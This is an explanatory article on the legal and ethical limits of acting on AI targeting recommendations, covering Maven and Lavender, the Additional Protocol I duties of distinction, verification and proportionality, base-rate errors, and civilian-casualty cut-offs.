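# Acting on AI recommendations to use force: ethical and legal limits

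## What is a machine recommendation to use force?

A machine recommendation to use force is a proposal, made by software, that a person attack something, attack it in a certain way, or hold off. The person may approve, change or reject the proposal. The software is a decision-support system, which provides information, predictions or proposals while a person still makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote them as intricate decision trees. Armed forces have since added machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data, and they now use it to find targets and plan attacks.

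The US Department of Defense has publicly shown how the Maven Smart System, targeting and planning software that Palantir builds for the US armed forces, produces a recommendation to use force. Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describe the sequence in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* A drone or satellite sends live pictures. A computer-vision model, software that recognises objects in images, finds a possible target and puts a yellow box around it on a user's screen. The user selects the box. Maven then shows the aircraft and other weapons near enough to strike, and an algorithm ranks them. The user compares them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect through the sensors.

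The user has had to judge two different things. The yellow box is a factual claim that a vehicle of a certain type is on that road, while the ranked list is a proposal for action. Neither establishes whether anyone should strike the vehicle at all. Maven's map can show where civilians live, but time, distance and fuel only concern getting a weapon to its target. Even if the label is correct and the first-ranked aircraft is the quickest, the attack could still be unlawful because a family is sheltering beside the vehicle.

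### What software supplies at each step of targeting

In a large operation, many people share the work that one user did in the demonstration. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published military doctrines into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and matching weapons to them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones. Within these phases, a possible target passes through smaller steps. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists these as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving.

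Software can contribute to each of these steps, though Blanchard and Bruun judged in June 2025 that its use for setting goals was still more an aspiration than a reality. They sort the outputs of such software into descriptions, predictions and recommendations, and a single system may produce all three. The table applies their scheme to the five most important tasks, with invented examples.

| Task | Example of an output | Kind of output | What a person still has to settle |
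|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a person or object | "Rocket launcher, 92% confidence" | Description | Is the label right? |
| Nominating a target | A building at the top of a strike list | Recommendation | Is it a lawful target, and worth attacking? |
| Estimating civilian harm | "Two civilian deaths expected" | Prediction | Does the estimate cover the people who are there now? |
| Choosing a weapon | "Use the smaller bomb, delayed fuse" | Recommendation | Would another weapon, or none, do less harm? |
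| Ranking courses of action | "1. Strike now. 2. Wait for nightfall." | Recommendation | Which options and which costs are missing? |

Wood and colleagues distinguish more sharply between systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. The first kind takes over analysis, but they argue that the second lets people hand over the decision about who might live or die. They concede that both kinds can make the same mistake. Their main example of a system that nominates targets is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly gives individuals a risk score based on data such as phone contacts and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack.

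The distinction is useful, but it depends on how a unit uses the output. If a unit strikes whatever the software labels a launcher, the label serves as a target nomination, even if the manual calls it something else.

How the software reaches its output also matters to the person who has to check it. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of an older program that calculates an aircraft's range from fuel and speed. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. With machine learning, it is often hard to trace why an input led to a particular output. Maven now also includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CSIS cites a former technology chief of the programme, who said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

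Zhou, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, warn that when several systems feed the same decision, an error can cascade from one output to the next. Suppose a model labels a water truck as a truck carrying fuel for tanks. The nomination, the choice of weapon and the estimate of harm may all rest on that mistake, even if each would be sound for a fuel truck. Small error rates also add up without a cascade. If an attack depends on four independent outputs, each right 95% of the time, all four will be right only about 81% of the time.

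### Where advice ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The UN's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) had provisionally settled on wording similar to the description above in its *Rolling text* (2025), and it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a United Nations committee.

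In practice, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ in how a mistake leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The distinction between the two technologies therefore depends on how well that person guards against such mistakes.

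Some systems can either recommend force or use it themselves, depending on the mode they are in. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it alone. In other cases a human is still involved but has little left to do. A Palantir representative described to Janes, a defence publisher, a strike in which the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

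Volume has the same effect. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The US 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly twenty people when it used Maven in exercises. If twenty people divided 1,000 nominations among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to review each one. This calculation assumes Maven's maximum rate and doesn't describe how any unit works, but it shows how quickly approval could become routine. Zhou and Greipl use the term "human rubber stamp" for a person who launches an attack based on a machine's output without assessing whether the attack is lawful. If the officer would have approved anything that appeared on the screen, the machine chose the target.

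A high approval rate does not show whether an officer is checking nominations properly. An officer who approves 98 nominations in 100 may be careless, or may be carefully checking a very good list. The test is whether the officer would have stopped a bad nomination, which depends on having enough information, time and authority to change the outcome. Many writers call this meaningful human control, though the term has no agreed legal definition. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support tools can constrain or even exclude such involvement while appearing only to assist. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps.

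The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing, training and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but only for weapon systems. The Pentagon and Palantir maintain that Maven is not a weapon. When asked whether it was, the American general Christopher Donahue answered "Oh, absolutely", according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which relayed an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*.

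In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written after a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the definition cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a missile or in a command post. They add that the directive would then cover every AI agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That claim is broader than their definition, which would exclude software that produces a list and waits for an officer, however little the officer does, because such software does not itself engage targets.

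### What "optimal" means

A system that ranks options does so by a quantity called its objective function. If *A* is the set of options, *D* the data and *J* the objective function, the system recommends the option *a* in *A* with the best value of *J*(*a*, *D*), and calling that option "optimal" means only that it has this best value.

Take an invented case. A jet can strike in 6 minutes with 2 expected civilian deaths. A drone with a smaller warhead needs 16 minutes, with 0.5 expected deaths. The software gives each option a cost, and the lowest cost wins:

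cost = minutes to strike + *w* × expected civilian deaths

If *w* is 0, the jet's total is 6 and the drone's is 16, so the jet, with the lower total, is optimal. If *w* is 10, the totals are 26 and 21, so the drone is optimal. The ranking changes when *w* is about 6.7. Somebody chose *w*, perhaps a programmer years earlier, since no sensor can measure it. The officer who reads "optimal" on the screen may never learn the value of *w*.

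The other two terms can also mislead. If a second family has moved into the building since the last drone pass, *D* is wrong and the ranking is based on that error. If nobody included "do not strike" in *A*, it cannot rank first.

A military force can also set a constraint, which rules out an option regardless of its score. For example, a ban on any strike with more than one expected civilian death rules out the jet at every value of *w*. But the constraint uses the same estimates as the score, so if the software wrongly estimates 0.8 deaths from the jet, the jet remains an option.

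Zhou and Greipl argue that AI does well when people can translate a goal into a mathematical problem, and they give the choice of weapon as an example. They argue that the evaluations the law requires do not translate this way. But a weapon's blast also determines who else dies, so the choice of weapon becomes a mathematical problem only after someone has decided how much those deaths count.

Language models complicate the word further. A chatbot that isn't connected to a scoring program may call a plan the best one without having calculated a score, and then there is no *w* to ask about.

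### Advice, instruction and order

Advice gives a person a reason to act and leaves the choice open. An instruction directs someone to take a particular step, often as part of a procedure. An order comes from a person with the authority to command, and in most armed forces disobeying a lawful one is an offence. Software has no rank, so it cannot give an order, even if it displays the word "ENGAGE".

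An officer can turn a machine's recommendation into an order. Suppose a system puts a warehouse at the top of a list, a commander approves the list, and the staff send it to a squadron. The pilot now has an order to strike the warehouse and may not know that a machine proposed it. A commander could also order the staff in advance to act on every nomination above a certain score. The commander would still hold the authority, but the software would select the targets.

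In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official said the department's position is that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This leaves open how responsibility is divided between the commander who adopted the advice and the pilot who received it as an order.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

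Deference means acting on a recommendation because the machine gave it, without deciding for oneself whether it is right. An officer who studies the video, recognises the launcher and then approves the strike is agreeing with the machine rather than deferring to it, although the two kinds of approval look the same in the log.

Deferring to automated advice can be reasonable, but it becomes automation bias when a person relies on the advice more than its reliability warrants. Some writers define the term more loosely, as trusting a machine's outputs more than one's own critical skills. By that definition, a navigator who prefers a satellite position to her own guess is biased, which seems wrong.

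The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice that is better than the available alternative. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time is better than a tired analyst who is right 60% of the time, but worse than a second drone pass that would settle the question.

Calibrated reliance means following advice as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a model labels vehicles correctly 95% of the time in open desert and 70% of the time in towns. If 90% of its test images show desert and the rest show towns, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. An officer who relies on that official figure in a town trusts the model far too much, because its accuracy there is only 70%.

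### What limits the person who decides

Even perfectly calibrated reliance on a machine does not settle what a person may do, because the limits on force come from law, orders and morality. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm, and requires attackers to take precautions. Orders, especially the rules of engagement that set when a force may use its weapons, are often stricter than the law. Morality can rule out an attack that both the law and the orders permit, such as one that would kill people for almost no gain.

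## What must a person check before attacking a target that a machine proposes?

An attacker must have good grounds to believe that the law permits an attack on the target, must do everything feasible to confirm this, and must stop if the belief turns out to be wrong. These duties are the same whether a scout or a computer proposed the target. They appear most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly governs wars between states.

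### The duties, in the order they arise

The first check is distinction, the rule in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I that parties must direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that carried ammunition last month may no longer qualify once the front has moved, so software can correctly identify a bridge and still propose an unlawful attack. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51(3)). A fighter who has surrendered is also protected, but a database entry made before the surrender won't show it.

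If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy isn't using them for military action.

Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. This duty applies to a commander who plans strikes from a machine-made list as well as to the officer who clicks "approve". Verification matters all the more because a later estimate of civilian harm won't reveal a mistaken identity, since it counts the misidentified person as the target. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* distinguishes civilians who die beside a real military target, after the attacker has weighed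 the risk to them, from civilians who die because someone misidentified them.

These duties continue after the attack is approved. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must do this, so it also applies to a pilot who sees children near the target. If a drone flies for 16 minutes before it strikes, somebody has to keep watching the target and be able to call the drone back.

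### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law still binds all three. It grows out of what states do because they believe the law requires it. Most lawyers count distinction, verification and the duty to call off a mistaken attack as customary law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the verification rule probably also applies as customary law in civil wars.

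Lawyers disagree about what the law requires when a target's status is in doubt. Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* said customary law did not require attackers to presume civilian status, and warned that such a presumption could encourage defenders to stop separating their forces from civilians. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Being a man of military age is not enough to overcome that presumption. Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, sets out both texts in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by several lawyers.

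The American rule still differs from the treaty's. Under the treaty, doubt triggers the presumption, whereas under the manual every assessment starts from the presumption and an attack may go ahead with some doubt left. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object that the new wording is stricter than the treaty because it tells soldiers to see their whole surroundings as civilian. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, discusses their objection in the same Articles of War series. The gap may be small in practice. Britain applies the treaty's presumption only when doubt is substantial, and Meier says no serious commentator thinks customary law requires the presumption whenever there is any doubt.

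Boothby considers Article 52(3), on objects, to be customary law. The Department of Defense is more guarded about Article 50(1), on persons. In 1985 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected that article in a memorandum, arguing that it would give guerrillas extra protection. In its Law of War Manual, the Department now says only that the text reflects its own view of customary law. The Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, acknowledged in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that this may not be the view of the whole US government.

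### What a reasonable commander may rely on

The law doesn't set a percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against looking for a single point at which an attacker is "certain enough". Lawyers ask instead what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information available at the time. The attacker's belief must be both honest and reasonable. How much checking is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to civilians, the danger to the attacker's own troops and the value of the target. Soldiers under fire from a window can act on less information than staff who are planning air strikes for next week.

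Criminal courts use a related test that is harder for prosecutors to meet. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that when a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. An attack can therefore breach the duty to verify without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

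Under this test, it can be reasonable for a commander to rely on software without seeing how it reached its output. The US manual lets commanders rely on information from other people or other means, and no army could fight otherwise. A commander who acts on an intercepted phone call, for example, seldom knows how the receiver works. But a commander who relies on software does need to know how often this kind of output has been wrong in conditions like the present ones, and whether any independent evidence supports it.

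Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes a stricter view, arguing that users who cannot see that a system's inferences are unreliable cannot meet their legal obligations. That seems too strong where good test results exist for the same terrain and type of target, because testers can measure an error rate without knowing how the software works internally. But such results are often missing. Human Rights Watch also points out that tests and simulations are incomplete, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for another. Without a relevant error rate, an officer who sees "92% confidence" on a screen learns little beyond which label the software ranked highest.

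The International Committee of the Red Cross concludes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment is unlikely to satisfy the law. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge outputs and to check them against another source. That source has to be separate. If two programs read the same drone video, their agreement is weak evidence, because a misleading shadow can lead both to the same error.

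A reasonable commander also has to allow for the staff's tendency to trust the machine's recommendations. The US manual describes measures against cognitive bias, such as training and red-teaming (having colleagues attack the reasoning), as going beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees, arguing that if commanders know that a bias leads to misidentified targets and that training reduces it, the training is one of the feasible precautions they must take. I think most readers of Article 57 would agree with him, because "everything feasible" has no exception for errors caused by the reviewer's own thinking.

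### Three stages at which the wrong person can enter the list

Wolf divides the making of a target into three steps: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. He argues that the duty to verify covers all of them. He illustrates the steps with two Israeli systems, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", the second of which reportedly alerts operators when a listed person gets home. His account of both comes from a contested report in *+972 Magazine*. Israel has argued that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which it says people verify targets as they would without AI.

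Legal qualification means deciding which class of people or objects the law permits a force to attack, for example the members of an armed group's fighting wing. The error is to define the class too broadly. If a commander defines it as everyone on the group's payroll, it may include teachers and clerks, and even software that identifies them flawlessly will then list people the force may not lawfully attack. The precaution is a careful legal review of the definition before anyone runs the software. An officer who reviews one name at a time will probably miss this error, because every name fits the definition. Wolf found little sign that states use or plan to use AI for this stage.

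Classification means deciding whether a particular person belongs to the class. Software can look for the fact that makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, or for a proxy, meaning a sign that tends to accompany that fact. A uniform is usually a good proxy. Lavender's reported proxies included frequent changes of phone and address, which are much weaker because families fleeing bombardment also change address. Weak signs can be informative in combination but can also mislead, especially if the training data come from a place where most fighters belonged to one ethnic group and most civilians to another.

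Precautions begin long before a name reaches an officer. The military can measure how often the system flags civilians, pick better proxies, raise the score at which the system flags someone, or use a slower human method if that makes fewer mistakes. In one of Wolf's invented examples, 99% of people who match the whole profile are fighters, but only half of all fighters match it fully. Accepting a 90% match finds more fighters but also flags more civilians, so whoever sets the cutoff is deciding how much risk to put on civilians.

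Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, written after a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, proposes another check before deployment, a pass/fail test of whether the software refrains from recommending a strike when a protected emblem such as the red cross is visible. It also describes attacks on civilian cars in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, each after someone had loaded water jugs. The article suggests that software may have matched the loading to old car-bomb patterns, but concedes that nobody can know how the attackers chose those targets. Even if that explanation is wrong, the emblem test is a good idea because it takes no time from the officer who later has to approve a strike.

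The officer can look through the file and ask whether it seems right. Wolf calls this a human plausibility test and admits that it is close to gut feeling. A better check uses a fact that the software has not used. In the reported use of Lavender, that fact was whether the person was male. The check could remove women flagged by mistake, but it could not distinguish male civilians from male fighters.

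At the identification and location stage, someone has to establish that the person found is the person on the list. If a phone is used to locate someone, the owner's brother may be carrying it. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. The precautions are stricter matching criteria and a separate check, such as live video that shows who is carrying the phone. Soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform can usually skip this stage because the person they have classified is standing in front of them. When a system picks people from data and finds them days later, both the classification and the identification have to be correct.

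### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose a force screens 100,000 men, of whom 3,000 are fighters, and its software flags 90% of the fighters. The share of flagged men who are fighters depends heavily on how many of the other 97,000 the software also flags.

| | Flags 1% of the others | Flags 10% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Others flagged | 970 | 9,700 |
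| Share of flagged men who are fighters | 74% | 22% |
| Share of all 100,000 men sorted correctly | 98.7% | 90% |

The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is

share of flagged men who are fighters = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of fighters among everyone screened, *s* the share of fighters whom the system flags, and *f* the share of others whom it flags. When *p* is small, even a low *f* produces many false alarms, because there are so many others.

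The right-hand column is alarming because 78% of the men that system flags are not fighters. A manufacturer could still honestly call it 90% accurate in three ways, since it finds 90% of fighters, clears 90% of everyone else and sorts 90% of all the men correctly. A program that flagged nobody would sort 97% of the men correctly.

"90% accurate" could also mean that 90% of flagged men are fighters, which is much closer to what the approver needs to know. To reach that while still finding 2,700 fighters, the system could flag only 300 of the men who are not fighters, or about 0.3%. The figure would hold only where a similar share of the men are fighters. If the force uses the better system in the table, unchanged, in a district with 300 fighters among 100,000 men, the share of flagged men who are fighters falls from 74% to 21%.

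Locating the men adds errors. If the tracking is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the earlier ones, only about 66% of strikes on the 74% list would hit a correctly flagged fighter.

No rule sets a minimum probability for an attack, and soldiers under fire may have to act on odds worse than 74%. But a staff with time to check would know that roughly one man in four on its list is a civilian, without knowing which ones. If it attacked on the flag alone, it would skip the verification that Article 57 requires. The 22% list is worse still. Wolf notes that using a method with an extremely high rate of false alarms may amount to an indiscriminate attack if nobody corrects them, and no argument about cost would make that lawful.

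### When there is no time to check

An attacker must verify a target only as far as is feasible. Feasible usually means practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if the harm it would spare civilians outweighs the military disadvantage it would cause. A check that halves the false alarms is worth a considerable delay if two in ten flagged people are civilians, but perhaps not if one in a hundred is.

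When armies describe the burden of checking targets, they mention time most often. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use a shortage of time to excuse cursory checks if it created the shortage itself. By this reasoning, an army that adopts a tool because it shortens the time between finding a target and striking it has chosen the shortage. In 2025 British forces tried out ASGARD, a prototype presented as cutting this process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch's argument is attractive, but its briefing cites legal scholarship and no court ruling, and the usual definition of feasibility doesn't mention who caused the circumstances.

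Militaries reply that war is a contest of speed and that what is "feasible" depends partly on operational need. The Defense Department says the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments, including in high-intensity conflict. Wolf also counts delay, extra staff and missed targets as military disadvantages. If an army finds an enemy launcher but takes too long to check it, the launcher may fire first and kill some of the army's soldiers.

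Both arguments are easier to judge with a particular target in mind. If a rocket crew will fire in 90 seconds, the enemy has set the deadline, and a short check may be all that is feasible, even if only fast software could have spotted the crew in time. There is more time to check a man who has been on a list for three weeks and is asleep at home. If an officer spends 20 seconds on his file, as +972 reported of Lavender's users, the likely reason is the length of the queue. The force can shorten the queue by flagging fewer people or assigning more reviewers, and it can leave some names alone, because the law does not oblige it to attack everyone the software proposes.

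The better system in the table flagged 3,670 men. One officer could review them all in about 20 hours at 20 seconds each, while spending half an hour on each would take 46 officers a 40-hour week. If the longer review removed 80% of the civilians and wrongly dropped 5% of the fighters, the list would lose 776 civilians and 135 fighters, and about 93% of the remaining men would be fighters. A large army that can spare 46 officers for a week would struggle to argue that this review is infeasible. A small force under bombardment might be able to argue this, but it would still have to explain why it needed to strike all those men that week.

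Armies themselves have treated slowing down as practicable. The ICRC cites a 2016 US Army guide in support of using "tactical patience", which means waiting longer before an attack, to reduce civilian casualties. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to check the target, and that takes staff. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers and abolished "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians. If a force later argues that it had too few people to verify its targets, the objection to time pressure of its own making also applies to that shortage.

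## Can a machine's estimate settle whether civilian harm is excessive?

A machine's estimate of civilian harm cannot settle whether that harm is excessive, because the law requires weighing it against the expected military advantage, which the estimate does not cover. This rule, called proportionality, applies even when an attacker has verified a target. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack not to launch one that fails this test. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* treats the protocol's main targeting rules as customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states.

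The proportionality rule has three parts: the predicted harm, the expected advantage, and the judgment of whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. A machine can forecast the harm and part of the advantage. For example, software might estimate that a bomb has an 80% chance of cutting a bridge and that repairs would take four days. But whether four days matter depends on what the commander intends to do on the far bank this week.

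Predicting civilian harm is different from judging whether it is excessive. The treaty doesn't define "excessive", and JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) attributes this to diplomatic compromise. Even if everyone knew that the attack would kill three civilians and close the bridge for four days, two honest officers could still disagree about whether to go ahead. More surveillance wouldn't help them, because deaths and days of delay have no common unit. A programmer could create one by giving civilian deaths a weight in a formula, but would then be making the judgment in advance for every bridge, without knowing what any of them was used for.

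As with verification, the test for excessive harm depends on what the commander knows before the attack, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains. A machine's low estimate of civilian harm does not protect a commander who ignored a report of a wedding next to the target.

### How a force estimates civilian harm

Armed forces call the forecast a collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) required senior US commanders to use a standard method when they evaluated proportionality. According to the trade publication Defense Daily, US commands now follow a later, classified version. The 2015 method has five levels. Analysts start with what stands near the target, work through the choice of weapon, and at the fifth level estimate casualties. They use tables of each weapon's effects and of population density.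 In simplified form, the last step is

expected casualties = floor area within the weapon's reach × people per unit of area × share of those people whom the weapon would kill or injure

In a hypothetical strike, 2,000 square metres of housing are within reach of the blast. The population table gives 15 people per 1,000 square metres at night and 5 by day, and the weapon would kill or injure a fifth of them, so the estimate is 6 casualties at night and 2 by day. If the families have taken in relatives who fled from another district, the true density at night may be 30, and the estimate should then be 12, even though the arithmetic behind the original 6 was correct.

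Machine learning could improve on the table by counting people in recent drone video, although it would miss anyone who stayed indoors. It could also trace effects beyond the blast radius. Under the Joint Chiefs' method, specialists already estimate casualties from toxic clouds and broken dams. Casualties are harder to estimate when a hospital loses power a week after a strike on a substation. A casualty count also does not measure damage to civilian property, which the rule covers too.

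An average also doesn't show how bad the outcome could be. "Two expected deaths" may mean that two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 5% chance of killing forty. A commander might reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, or wait to find out whether the forty people are there.

France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its estimation method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The estimate helps the commander weigh the risk against the advantage. That is a sensible purpose, but forces have also used such estimates to decide who may approve a strike.

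### How a cut-off becomes a permission

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer must ask a superior to approve an attack. Headquarters sets it as policy to determine who decides, much as a company might let a manager spend up to $10,000 without asking the finance director. Expected civilian harm can be below the cut-off and still be excessive.

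Suppose the cut-off is 10 expected civilian deaths. It determines who can approve a strike, but it doesn't mark the legal limit. A colonel may decide alone on a strike on two lookouts that would probably kill 9 civilians, but should almost certainly refuse. A strike on a rocket depot that would kill 12 needs a general's approval and may well be lawful.

*Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note by the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2025), warns that a fixed benchmark for civilian deaths can replace the case-by-case assessment of whether the harm is excessive. A strike with an estimate below the benchmark can go ahead without higher approval or further legal checks. If the colonel's staff only check whether the estimate is under 10, they haven't considered whether 9 deaths are excessive for a strike on two lookouts.

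Analysts also face pressure to keep their estimates low. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had given the commander of that war more authority to approve strikes that could kill civilians. Asking a higher headquarters took time, and fleeting targets could escape. An analyst who knows this also knows that, when the cut-off is 10, an estimate of 11 will delay the strike and could let the target escape. Six defence officials told the newspaper that the allowable number of civilian casualties followed a sliding scale, depending on the target's value and location. A sliding scale is closer to the law than a flat number because it partly accounts for military advantage, but it still sorts targets into classes before anyone has looked at the particular attack.

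The Pentagon dropped cut-offs for expected civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, Washington director of Human Rights Watch, defended them in Defense Daily, arguing that they force commanders to discuss before a campaign what civilian casualties are acceptable. Her argument has some merit, since abolishing a number does not by itself make anyone deliberate, and cut-offs had also held back commanders who wanted to strike. A cut-off of zero, for instance, sends every strike with an expected civilian death to a more senior officer.

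Neither the proportionality rule nor a cut-off on expected civilian deaths per strike limits the total harm across many strikes. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* sets out that the rule weighs the harm from a specific attack against that attack's advantage. If software helps a force find and strike 300 targets instead of 30, and each strike is expected to kill 10 civilians, the expected total rises from 300 deaths to 3,000 without any officer exceeding a cut-off of 10.

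### The cut-offs reported for Gaza

The most serious allegation about cut-offs concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on the Israeli targeting system Lavender. Dorsey quotes an operator Abraham interviewed, who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if 20 civilians would be killed. In practice, the operator added, "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Dorsey also cites a December 2024 *New York Times* investigation, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters.

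The Israeli military rejected the account in *+972*. It said in April 2024 that its procedures require an assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and that it does not attack when it expects the harm to be excessive.

If the operator's account is right, the legal fault lies in applying the same number to different targets as well as in its size. A single allowance for everyone who had worn the uniform would treat a guard and a battalion commander as equally valuable targets, but the rule requires the attacker to weigh the advantage of the particular attack. Both accounts could also be partly true, since written procedures may require an individual assessment while tired staff treat the number as approval. Records of strikes that officers refused even though the estimate was below the cut-off would be good evidence of how they used the number. If there were hardly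 any such refusals among thousands of strikes on low-ranking men, officers were probably relying on the cut-off instead of assessing each strike.

### Does the number push out the judgment?

Dorsey argues more broadly that software which presents civilian harm as a calculation displaces the judgment the law requires. The trend is older than AI, and her main example is cut-offs. AI adds speed and volume, and it presents its outputs as statistically optimised, which discourages commanders from questioning them. A commander who mostly checks numbers may gradually stop asking what they leave out. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

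The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that decision aids change legal reasoning itself. A guided bomb might cut the expected deaths from 20 to 3, but the commander still had to judge whether that harm was excessive. Decision software can become part of that judgment. For example, a screen might show a green light marked "proportionate" because the strike resembles earlier ones that officers approved. The officer then considers whether there are grounds to overrule the light instead of whether the harm is excessive. The light provides no reason specific to the current operation, and if the earlier officers were too permissive, the software's assessments will be too.

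This argument is strong against software that decides whether civilian harm is excessive, but weaker against software that only estimates the harm. The tables and levels in the 2015 US method already structured how commanders thought about civilian harm, and a legal adviser's checklist does the same. Without any estimate, a commander would have to guess how many people live in a building, which would not be especially humane.

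### How far experts disagree

Those who favour more calculation can also point to how much people disagree when they apply the rule unaided. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 Americans without special expertise. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small airbase, and was told that no less harmful way of gaining the same advantage existed.

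Participants who considered the target legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if no civilians died, permissible almost regardless of how many died, or permissible up to a number of deaths they named. They could also decline to answer. The table shows the numbers they named. The "spread" is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which contains the middle half of those numbers.

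| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: spread | Airbase: median | Airbase: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 125 | 450 | 50 | 85 |
| Military officers | 50 | 183 | 50 | 80 |
| Public | 47.5 | 90 | 40 | 88 |

Experts did not agree on how many deaths to allow. For the headquarters, the middle half of the academics' answers ranged from 50 to 500 deaths, and even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. Experts did understand the principle better than the public. They chose the two extreme answers less often, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target.

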